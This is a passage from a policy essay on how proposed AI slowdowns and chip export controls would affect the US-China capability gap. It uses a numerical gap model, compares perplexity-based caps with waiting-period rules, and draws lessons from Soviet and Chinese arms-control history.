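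The order also hit British and Japanese users, and most users in China were already barred, so it is weak evidence of a plan against China in particular. It is better evidence that officials were really worried, since they cut an American company off from part of its market while their president wanted to win the AI race. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that Washington thought the models were dangerous and that it thought first of keeping them from foreigners.

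Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned customers draws a similar line, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier AI company had such a ban. It excludes a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore however careful the firm is, while a careless American firm can often buy access. Ownership matters for security because the Chinese state can pressure a parent company, and customers can use access to a model to copy it. But these are reasons to fear what China might gain, and they would apply even if the technology were completely safe.

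### Speaking to two audiences

Anyone who wants the United States to slow down AI development must first persuade Americans, many of whom fear losing to China. The obvious way to reassure them is to promise that the United States will keep its lead. Amodei did this in September when he wrote that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but the same promise confirmed Beijing's suspicion that calls for restraint are meant to contain China.

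Amodei had good reason to expect the objection. The day after the essay appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Leavy (2026, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*) argued that a country could win either by supplying the open model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both.

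Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been saying similar things for months. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, a remark reported by the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). But he is also one of the officials responsible for talking to China about AI. In early October he criticised AI companies for raising the alarm without offering solutions, and said the United States would propose a system with China for warning of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

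Safety campaigners also tailor their arguments to the same audience. The Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which Chinese scientists also signed. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues for stopping chip smuggling on the grounds that chips decide the AI race and that China "can't compete without our chips". The Fund may have picked the argument most likely to work in Congress, but the Chinese signatories can read it too. In 1946, Soviet diplomats similarly kept quoting the assurances that Acheson had written to calm Americans about the atomic plan.

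An advocate who cared only about safety and one who cared only about the lead would both promise Congress to protect the lead, because neither could make much progress otherwise. A rival can therefore infer little about an advocate's motive from the promise, or from a warning about the danger. There is other evidence that Anthropic's promise is sincere. In March 2025, long before it called for pacing, the company urged "decisive action to maintain technological leadership", according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*.

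A rival can learn more about what the leader could deliver. Politicians who promise voters that a slowdown won't sacrifice the country's lead will suffer politically if they then sign a deal that lets China catch up. Fearon calls this kind of commitment tying hands, but here it makes it harder to grant the concession Beijing would most like. The political scientist Robert Putnam called diplomacy a two-level game in 1988, because negotiators need terms that both the other government and their own legislature will accept. If Congress would approve only a limit that preserves the American lead, and China would sign only one that lets it catch up, no deal is possible, even if everyone involved sincerely fears AI.

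Private reassurance is unlikely to solve this. If an American envoy told Beijing that parity would be acceptable, Chinese officials would ask why the president was telling voters the opposite and whether the next president would feel bound by the assurance.

The promise doesn't satisfy every sceptic at home either. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told AI companies to slow down on their own if they were scared and to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic". He pointed out that they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

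### Does a lead buy time for safety?

People who want both pacing and chip controls have a serious reply to the charge of containment. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) explains their argument that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down at the same time.

A leader that slows down alone can't gain more extra time than its lead without being overtaken, unless its rival is partly copying it and slows down too. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but Epoch AI puts the average American lead over China at seven months. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies carried on as before, China would catch up in seven months. If the Americans went at half speed, China would need 14 months, but the Americans would make seven months' worth of progress in that time,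 so they would still gain only seven extra months. This limit may help explain why Anthropic preferred a lead of 12 to 24 months in its May policy paper, which matches the extra time Amodei asked for in September.

The reasoning is coherent, but a rival can't know in advance how the leader will use the time. The leader could use all of it to race further ahead, and some supporters of the controls seem to want that. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June that keeping American chips from China would let the United States "advance ourselves more ahead", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes one chip security bill as an attempt to slow Chinese AI and give America more time to improve its own.

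Another defence is that being behind makes China willing to talk. When the two governments discussed AI guardrails at the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He may be partly right, since a government that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from limits on the leader. But Beijing was already calling for international talks on AI governance in 2023, and Chinese scientists have their own fears about the technology. Bessent's explanation could also discourage talks. If China negotiates only because it is behind, Washington has a reason never to let it catch up, and Chinese officials may wonder what they could gain by negotiating.

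### How much the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Chinese executives have said the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in the short term. These statements are fairly good evidence, because companies don't usually advertise their weaknesses to customers and investors. However, an executive might exaggerate in the hope of government help.

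The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 percent. It also says that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on chips from Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia. But not all of the gap in computing power is due to export controls, because American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway.

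The controls have also leaked. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that smuggling and loopholes appeared to have let "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology reach China. One loophole opened when the Trump administration shelved the Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese companies then bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the government clarified only on May 31, 2026 that the 2023 rules had required licences for these sales all along. The Foundation for American Innovation cites reports that Kimi K3, one of China's best models, was developed using restricted Blackwell chips. If so, the controls failed to keep those chips out of China, but a leading Chinese developer still preferred them to any Chinese-made chips.

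China has kept its models within months of the frontier with roughly a fifth of America's computing power. Chinese developers must have made up much of the difference through efficient methods, copying, or chips that don't appear in the estimates. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls would deprive American companies of markets and profits, and were futile because China could combine large numbers of weaker chips. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) agrees with him. But Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips, and the complaints from Liang and Wang make "futile" too strong. The controls have probably slowed China somewhat, but nobody has shown by how many months, because that would require knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

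The table shows Rhodium Group's estimates of how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use under two future scenarios. In one, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips from the big American cloud providers. In the other, the government withdraws the H200 licences and strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access.

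| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking stays weak | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls would make a large difference in 2027, but if Chinese chipmaking grew strongly, the gap would fall to five by 2030, lower than in 2027 under either policy. A leader relying on controls to gain time for safety might therefore have only a few years when they work well. Amodei expects the worst danger in those same years, and that is also when he most wants China's cooperation.

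## Limits on the frontier compared with limits on who can catch up

Chip controls and a speed limit on AI research would both slow AI, but they would slow different countries first. A frontier-binding cap falls first on whoever has the most advanced systems. A diffusion-limiting control restricts the spread of chips, models or knowledge, so it falls first on those who lack them. One way to tell them apart is to ask whose plans would have to change on the day a proposal took effect. A ceiling on the size of training runs would disrupt the company planning the largest one, while a ban on exporting advanced chips would disrupt that company's foreign rivals instead.

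Limits on who can catch up don't have to be hostile. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. But a leading country can also impose such limits on its own, as the United States did with chip exports in 2022.

### A model of the gap

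The numbers in this model are illustrative. The leader stands at 100 on some scale of AI capability and the trailing state at 92. Each gains 1 point a month, so the trailing state needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. American government testers found about the same lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows where each side would be after a year.

| Policy | Leader | Trailing state | Gap | What the gap does later |
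|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 112 | 104 | 8 | Stays at 8 |
| Fixed cap at 106 | 106 | 104 | 2 | Closes by month 14 |
| Both at half speed | 106 | 98 | 8 | Stays at 8 |
| Only the leader at half speed | 106 | 104 | 2 | Closes by month 16 |
| Controls slow the trailing state to 0.6 | 112 | 99.2 | 12.8 | Keeps growing |
| Leader at 0.5, trailing state at 0.3 | 106 | 95.6 | 10.4 | Keeps growing |

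Four of these policies leave the leader at 106 after a year. Someone who worried only about the most capable system in the world would have no reason that year to prefer one of them over another, but the trailing state would care a great deal, because it could end up anywhere from 95.6 to 104 depending on the policy. Controls on the trailing state alone leave the leader at 112, the same as with no limit.

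Halving both states' speeds holds the gap at 8 points and looks like the fairest arrangement, but it also doubles the time the trailing state needs to reach the leader's present level, to 16 months. One government could therefore correctly say that the treaty keeps the gap constant, while the other correctly says that it lengthens the lag. A shared slowdown helps the leader if what matters is how long it has an ability that its rival lacks.

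The last row combines a slowdown at home with chip controls abroad, the kind of package Amodei proposed in September. Both sides slow down, but the trailing state would need almost 27 months to reach 100.

### Where the cap sits

A cap closes the gap only if it is at or above the leader's position. If the two states agreed on a cap of 90, below both their positions, neither could train anything better than it already had. Unless they also retired their existing models, the leader would keep its 8-point lead for as long as the agreement lasted. So the strictest caps, which do most to prevent an accident, can work like the freeze in the opening example. A cap of 150 would be too loose, because the leader would take more than four years to reach it.

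A cap just above the leader's position, at 101, would close the gap by month 9. A trailing state might still dislike it. If that state had been gaining 1.5 points a month, it would have drawn level by month 16 without a cap and then pulled ahead, which the cap would prevent. It also can't be sure that the leader is at 100. If the leader already had a secret model at 106, a cap of 106 would give it sole use of the best permitted system for 14 months instead of eight.

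Many current proposals involve limits that rise over time, and who gains from them depends on the details of the waiting rule. If regulators hold everyone at 106 for four months after the leader gets there and then lift the limit, the trailing state keeps advancing while the leader waits and regains 4 points. If each developer must instead wait four months after its own arrival at 106, the leader waits from month 6 to month 10, the trailing state waits from month 14 to month 18, and the lag is still eight months at the end. The two rules would be easy to confuse in a press release, but only the first shortens the lead, because it lifts the limit for everyone on the same date.

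### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the trailing state's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. If half of the one point it gains each month came from copying the leader, and copying slowed in step with the leader, then halving the leader's speed would cut the trailing state's speed to 0.75 points a month. The gap would take 32 months to close instead of 16. If all of the trailing state's progress came from copying, the gap would never close, and the leader could slow down alone without risking its lead.

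There are also more than two competitors. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a company in a third country can start from roughly the trailing state's level without training a model itself. A cap that only the two leading states accept would leave that company free to exceed it, and chip controls don't stop the company from downloading the weights.

Secret work would change the results quickly. If both states agreed to halve their speed and the leader secretly continued at full speed, the gap would be 14 points after a year. If the trailing state cheated instead, it would catch up in 16 months.

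Countries with the same score can also differ in strength. By one estimate, the United States has five times as much AI computing capacity as China. Two countries with equally good models would not be equally powerful if one could run five times as many copies. One country could also lead in programming while another led in robotics, so which country a cap restricted would depend on the ability it covered.

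### Limits on computing power

American companies that want to slow down haven't agreed on what to limit. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) name three candidates: what models can do, how much computing power goes into them, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones.

Computing power is the easiest of these to count. The most demanding proposal is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, track AI chips, and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. The best models of both countries are already past that limit, so the treaty would stop both at once. Because it would let people keep using safe current AI applications, it would also tend to preserve any lead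 in existing models. MIRI wants to stop superintelligence, not to protect an American lead, but a Chinese negotiator would have reason to ask what happens to existing models.

A looser idea is to limit new data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before the September summit, proposed that the United States and China cap the gigawatts each may add. It argued that recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a long delay. Gigawatt-sized sites are also visible from space, which makes them easier to find than uranium enrichment plants.

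A limit on additions treats the two countries equally only if they start equal. Suppose the United States has 75 units of capacity and China has 15, and each may add 10. The ratio falls from 5 to 3.4, but the United States is still 60 units ahead. If neither may add anything, the ratio stays at 5. The plan lets other countries build more to serve their own populations, and a similar allowance for China would turn the plan into a limit on the leader. As it stands, the United States would probably give up more construction than China while keeping the larger stock of capacity.

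Limits on computing power also weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred OpenAI's measure to computing power for this reason.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

That measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model reads a vast amount of text and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Testers then give it text it hasn't seen and check what probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

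loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

On November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He thinks most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a good predictor, which other techniques then harness. He published OpenAI's own results back to GPT-3.5, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

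Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on this in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30). They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

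If the proposal set a numerical limit, it would bind the leader first. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They say only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in calling this a fancy way of saying there are no limits, since a promise to stop when monitoring fails would mean something if outsiders could tell when it had failed. But for now a rival can't tell which row in the model the proposal describes. Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, which a suspicious reader will notice.

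On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. According to Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137.

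Kaplan's other objections concern what companies would do under a cap. They could change their measured result by changing how they train or how they format the test. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks might be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Progress might then jump once the limit rose. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

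OpenAI's history supports the complaint about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, its pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and little else until 2026. The scores then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, so the same limit would be severe today. Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the scores, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

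Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides the best estimate of how much a perplexity cap would slow progress. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and separates the effect of the underlying model's perplexity from that of the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. A perplexity cap would therefore slow progress by about half at most, with an uncertainty range of a quarter to two-thirds.

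In the gap model, a perplexity cap that held both states to the leader's present level would close about half of the gap and preserve the rest. The leader keeps improving by 0.52 points a month through reinforcement learning and other methods. The trailing state continues at full speed for eight months, until its pretraining is as good as the leader's, and then slows to the same rate. By then the gap has shrunk from 8 points to about 4, and it stays there.

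That calculation relies heavily on Ivanov's estimate, which he isn't sure applies to closed models or to companies under a cap. Some of the open-weight developers may also have improved by distilling closed models more advanced than their own, which the leader can't do, so the leader may improve more slowly than estimated. With more effort going into reinforcement learning, it could just as easily improve faster.

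Perplexity would also be awkward to use in a treaty. Each company measures it with its own text and software, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Developers might also be able to raise it artificially. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. A shared test could solve the first problem, but OpenAI and a Chinese laboratory would hardly let each other write it.

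### Speed limits and licences

Amodei's second essay on pacing, from November, turns his September plan into five principles for American law. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and further internal training.
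- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as they already do at Anthropic.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

All five would bind the leader first. The waiting period is the most novel and would limit recursive self-improvement directly. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily started with 14. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so the effect depends on how much better the new one is at research. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and makes research 20 percent faster than the last one did. With a three-month wait, researchers would work at the old speed half the time, making them about 8 percent slower overall. If the new model doubled the speed of research,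 the same wait would make them 25 percent slower. The rule would therefore slow research only a little now but much more if AI began to improve itself, and it would most slow the first developer to reach that point.

A waiting period that starts when each company finishes its own model would also preserve the lag if both countries adopted it. If only the United States adopts it, American companies slow down and China gains. Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China, so he has a practical reason to ask for tighter chip controls at the same time. His five principles alone resemble the row in which only the leader slows down, and a Chinese reader who judged him by them would see an American company asking for limits on itself. But his whole programme, including the chip controls, resembles the bundle, which the same reader would see as widening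 the gap.

Congress has begun to consider limits on the frontier. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. A rule about release would do less to narrow the gap with rivals than a rule about training, because a company that can't release a model may still use it to build the next one and so stay ahead in the capabilities that matter most to a rival.

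### Chips and open weights

Chip controls are the clearest example of a policy that limits diffusion, but their supporters also count them as safety policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) lists them with transparency laws and data on jobs as measures that safety advocates backed to keep options open while the risks were still uncertain. He also compares frontier models to airliners and calls for power to block or withdraw unsafe ones. Together, these proposals would subject the leader to inspection and deny its rival chips. The Decoder reports that Amodei also wanted democracies to share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, an approach it associates with Cold War logic.

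Limits on publishing model weights are harder to classify. Their obvious purpose is to stop anyone from releasing a model that could help make a biological weapon, a danger that doesn't depend on the developer's nationality. But the top American companies already keep most of their weights private, so an agreed ban would change very little for them. It would change a great deal for Chinese companies that win users by publishing, and it would hurt everyone who builds on their models.

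An American ban on releasing open models that bound only American developers would stop Chinese companies from learning from new American open models, but it would also leave the market for open models to China. China would find it easier to accept a limit that applied only to models above a certain level of danger. But the first Chinese company to cross that threshold would no longer be able to compete in its usual way, by releasing its models openly, while its American counterpart could keep selling access.

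The table sorts the proposals by whom they would bind first if they took effect now.

| Proposal | Whom it binds first | Does it need China's agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Both countries at once | Yes |
| Continuations' cap on new data centres | Whoever plans to build most, probably the United States | Yes |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | The leader, once they have numbers | Only to bind Chinese developers |
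| Amodei's five principles | American frontier companies | No |
| The three bills in Congress | American frontier companies | No |
| Chip controls | China | No |
| An agreed limit on open weights | Developers who publish, so mainly Chinese ones | Yes |

### The case for each kind of limit

The main argument for caps is that they deal with the danger where it first appears. If some level of capability is too risky for anyone, the leader will reach it first, and slowing the trailing state does nothing to prevent that. By accepting a cap, the leader also gives up part of its lead, which is much better evidence of its motives than imposing chip controls.

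Many Americans think a cap gives up too much because, in their view, an American lead protects other countries too. Anthropic's May policy paper argued that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This worry is weaker while a cap holds, because neither side builds the dangerous system first, but it returns if the cap breaks down. A leader that was 8 points ahead would then start the new race with an advantage it would lack if it had let its rival catch up. A lead therefore matters less to someone who expects the agreement to last, which makes verification valuable to the leader as well as to its rival.

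Controls work without a rival's consent, which may take a long time to get. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's rejection of pacing reflects current geopolitics and could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A government that thinks the danger is a year away may not want to wait for that. Controls also address misuse, which caps mostly don't. A cap of 106 would permit any model below that level, including some that could break into hospital computer systems. Keeping chips and weights away from hostile armies and criminals reduces that risk. If controls also leave fewer countries able to reach the frontier, fewer have to agree on a cap.

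Chip controls are poorly targeted at misuse, however, since a criminal can rent or download a model. They also tend to acquire another purpose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that in 2021 and 2022 American concern about misuse in general turned into concern about China, and that slowing China then became a goal of its own. The American aim of keeping as large a lead in chips as possible supports that reading.

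The disagreement is largely about whether AI is dangerous whoever has it or mainly in the wrong hands. Someone who believes only the first should prefer caps, and someone who believes only the second should prefer controls. A proposer such as Amodei believes both and asks for both, but the two policies can work against each other. In the model, after a year of controls alone, the leader is at 112 and the trailing state is at 99.2. If the leader then proposed a cap at 112 and kept the controls, the trailing state would need another 21 months to catch up, compared with the eight it would have needed without the controls.

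## Telling sincere fear of containment from bargaining

A trailing state that rejects a cap may really believe the cap would hold it down. Or it may think it could live with the cap but complain anyway, hoping for better terms, more time or a chance to embarrass the leader. Both kinds of government will publicly call the cap containment, so the charge alone doesn't prove that a government is sincere, just as the leader's warning didn't prove that the leader was. Five questions help tell the two kinds apart.

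| Question | If the state fears containment | If it is bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Does it object in private too? | Yes, often more bluntly | Officials discuss the charge as a tactic |
| What happens when the disputed term goes? | It moves toward agreement | It finds a new objection |
| Does it make a counteroffer? | One it could live with if the leader agreed | One it expects the leader to refuse |
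| Does it act on the danger at home? | Yes, if it also believes in the danger | It warns foreigners and leaves its own developers alone |
| Does the objection fade once it has caught up? | Yes | It fades when somebody pays for it, whatever the gap |

What a state does at home is mainly evidence of whether it believes in the danger. A state that restrains its own developers but refuses a joint limit probably dislikes the terms, so better terms might win it over. A state that sees no danger has little reason to want any limit. All five answers can mislead, as the Soviet and Chinese records show.

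### What Soviet officials told one another

On September 27, 1946, while diplomats argued over the Baruch Plan, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, sent Moscow a secret report that described the United States as striving for world supremacy. Soviet delegates were making the same charge in public, so the report is consistent with sincere fear. But Novikov later recalled that Molotov, the foreign minister, had shaped it so heavily that he hardly considered it his own. Officials who can be ruined for disagreeing have good reason to repeat the official line even in secret. A private document is better evidence of sincere belief when its author took a risk by writing it, or when it contradicts the government's public position.

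*The Big Five* (1995) describes a contradiction of this kind. It was written by Aleksandr Savelyev, an arms control scholar, and Nikolai Detinov, a general who helped prepare Soviet negotiating positions. By their account, officials chose the site of the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk to save money, knowing that the location broke the 1972 treaty. Moscow publicly insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

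Five bodies had to agree on a Soviet arms control position: the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, the Central Committee staff and the commission that oversaw the arms industry. The same objection could therefore be a real fear in one body and a talking point in another. Soviet diplomats also didn't always know the facts about their own country's weapons. During the SALT talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians.

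Secret actions are usually better evidence of fear than secret words. In February 1983 the KGB told its London officers to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. The KGB didn't intend anyone in the West to see the order, so it is strong evidence that somebody senior was frightened. The London officers' replies are much weaker evidence. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, his colleagues doubted that an attack was coming but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them.

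### Conditions that changed

In October 1955 the United States met one Soviet objection to Open Skies by offering to include its overseas bases, but the Soviets still refused. The rule in the table would class this as bargaining, but the Soviets also wanted to hide how few bombers they had, and they couldn't give that reason without revealing the secret. A government may hide its real fear behind a more presentable one, so a new objection doesn't prove bad faith.

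Until February 1987, Gorbachev refused to scrap medium-range missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on his missile shield. He then dropped the condition, though Reagan had not met it. Notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev show that in March 1986 Gorbachev was already wondering whether the Soviets should stop fearing the shield, since the Americans were counting on that fear. His public demand had become firmer than his private worry justified, which looks like bargaining. He may also have been changing his mind gradually, as Soviet scientists told him that cheap countermeasures could defeat the shield and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, called it a Maginot line in space.

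Counteroffers are hard to interpret too. Gromyko's plan of June 1946 required little of Moscow, while under Kvitsinsky's bargain in the woods in 1982, Moscow would have given up most of the SS-20s facing Europe. Kvitsinsky's government hadn't authorised his offer and rejected it, even though on its terms alone it is much better evidence than Gromyko's of a government ready to deal.

### Fear and tactics in one meeting

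A speaker can fear containment and exploit the accusation of it at the same time. The Politburo met on May 31, 1983, just after Western leaders had endorsed NATO's missile plans at a summit in Williamsburg, Virginia. According to the minutes, Yuri Andropov told his colleagues that a highly dangerous anti-Soviet coalition was forming. In the same discussion, they considered how to mobilise public opinion in Western Europe and America against the missiles. A Western analyst who saw only the propaganda would have missed the fear. Even an analyst who recognised the fear might have mistaken the propaganda for independent evidence of it.

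In January 1986 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev really had decided to end the arms race, having grasped that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. That October, though, Gorbachev told the officials preparing for Reykjavik that the Pershing II was like a pistol at their temple, and that they would lose a new arms race because the country was already at the limit of its strength. The two records suggest that he worried less about invasion than about pressure and exhaustion, which is close to a fear of containment. Unlike Andropov, Gorbachev became more willing to compromise because of his fear.

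The distinction affects what to offer. A state that is mostly afraid should accept terms that remove the threat, even without other rewards, while one that is mostly bargaining will want those rewards and will keep complaining for as long as complaints seem to increase them.

### China and the nuclear treaties

China's nuclear record covers more than 30 years, long enough to apply all five tests. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. On July 31, less than 15 months before its own first nuclear test, China called the treaty "a big fraud" that would consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly and bind the hands of other countries.

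Beijing had made the same complaint in private. In August it revealed that it had sent Moscow three memoranda since September 1962, asking the Soviets not to sign away China's right to nuclear weapons. Beijing chose what to reveal during a bitter quarrel, but Moscow responded by accusing it of leaking secrets, which tends to confirm that the memoranda existed.

China also had good reason to be afraid. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to hand over a promised sample bomb, partly on the grounds that doing so could upset the test ban talks. Chinese engineers named their first bomb 596 after that month. On July 15, 1963, President Kennedy instructed his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, but China was right that the country proposing a test ban wanted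 to stop China from getting the bomb.

The counteroffer was much less convincing. Beijing proposed a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons when it had no bomb yet to give up and must have known the nuclear powers would refuse. So in 1963 China sincerely feared containment and also used it as propaganda.

Chinese fear of containment continued after the country's first bomb. In April 1986 two of its leading weapons designers, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, sent the leadership a confidential recommendation to speed up nuclear testing. They argued that the superpowers' designs were already near their theoretical limits, so those countries could stop testing with little loss and might press for a ban to keep others behind. The recommendation is strong evidence of what the two men privately believed, although weapons designers usually want more tests. A month earlier China had announced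 that it would hold no more tests in the atmosphere, where it had last tested in 1980. This followed the main rule of a treaty it had never signed, though by then it could test underground.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, after attacking it for years as discriminatory. It joined as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons, because it had exploded a bomb before the treaty's 1967 cut-off. Its objection faded once it had that privilege. A government that feared containment would be expected to act this way, but one that had never been afraid and simply wanted the status of a recognized nuclear power would have done the same.

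The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 required more of China, because it banned underground tests as well. China tested six times during the negotiations. Until June 1996, it also insisted on an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. It won a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve any on-site inspection. It held its last test on July 29 and signed on September 24.

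The final tests probably helped China finish smaller warheads for its new missiles, so a ban limited it less by the time it signed. But it had not caught up. It had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, which gave American designers far more data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. China therefore accepted the freeze that its own designers had feared when they warned of it in 1986. India, which had tested only once, objected that the treaty favoured the existing nuclear powers, refused to sign and tested again in 1998.

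"Learning Versus Adaptation" (1996), which the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston wrote before the treaty was finished, distinguishes two ways a state's arms control policy can change. A state learns when it changes its basic beliefs, for example by coming to think that arms control can make it safer. It adapts when it keeps its beliefs but changes its behaviour because its incentives have changed. Johnston concluded that Chinese arms control policy up to then showed mostly adaptation, although a growing community of arms control specialists might bring about some learning. In *Social States* (2008), he argued that material interests couldn't fully explain why China signed, since it accepted a real constraint without being paid or seriously threatened. Concern for its reputation seems to have mattered a good deal, because refusing would have left China blocking a treaty that most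 of the world wanted.

A state may object out of fear or to bargain, and it may stop objecting through learning or adaptation. If it has only adapted, it may object again when circumstances change. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that the size of China's force has followed its leaders' judgments about who its main adversary is. On that account, "caught up" meant having enough against a particular enemy, so an arsenal that was sufficient in the 1980s can become insufficient. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019.

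### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

Outsiders don't have the Politburo's minutes on AI, and they get only summaries of private talks between the US and Chinese governments. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", while China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail.

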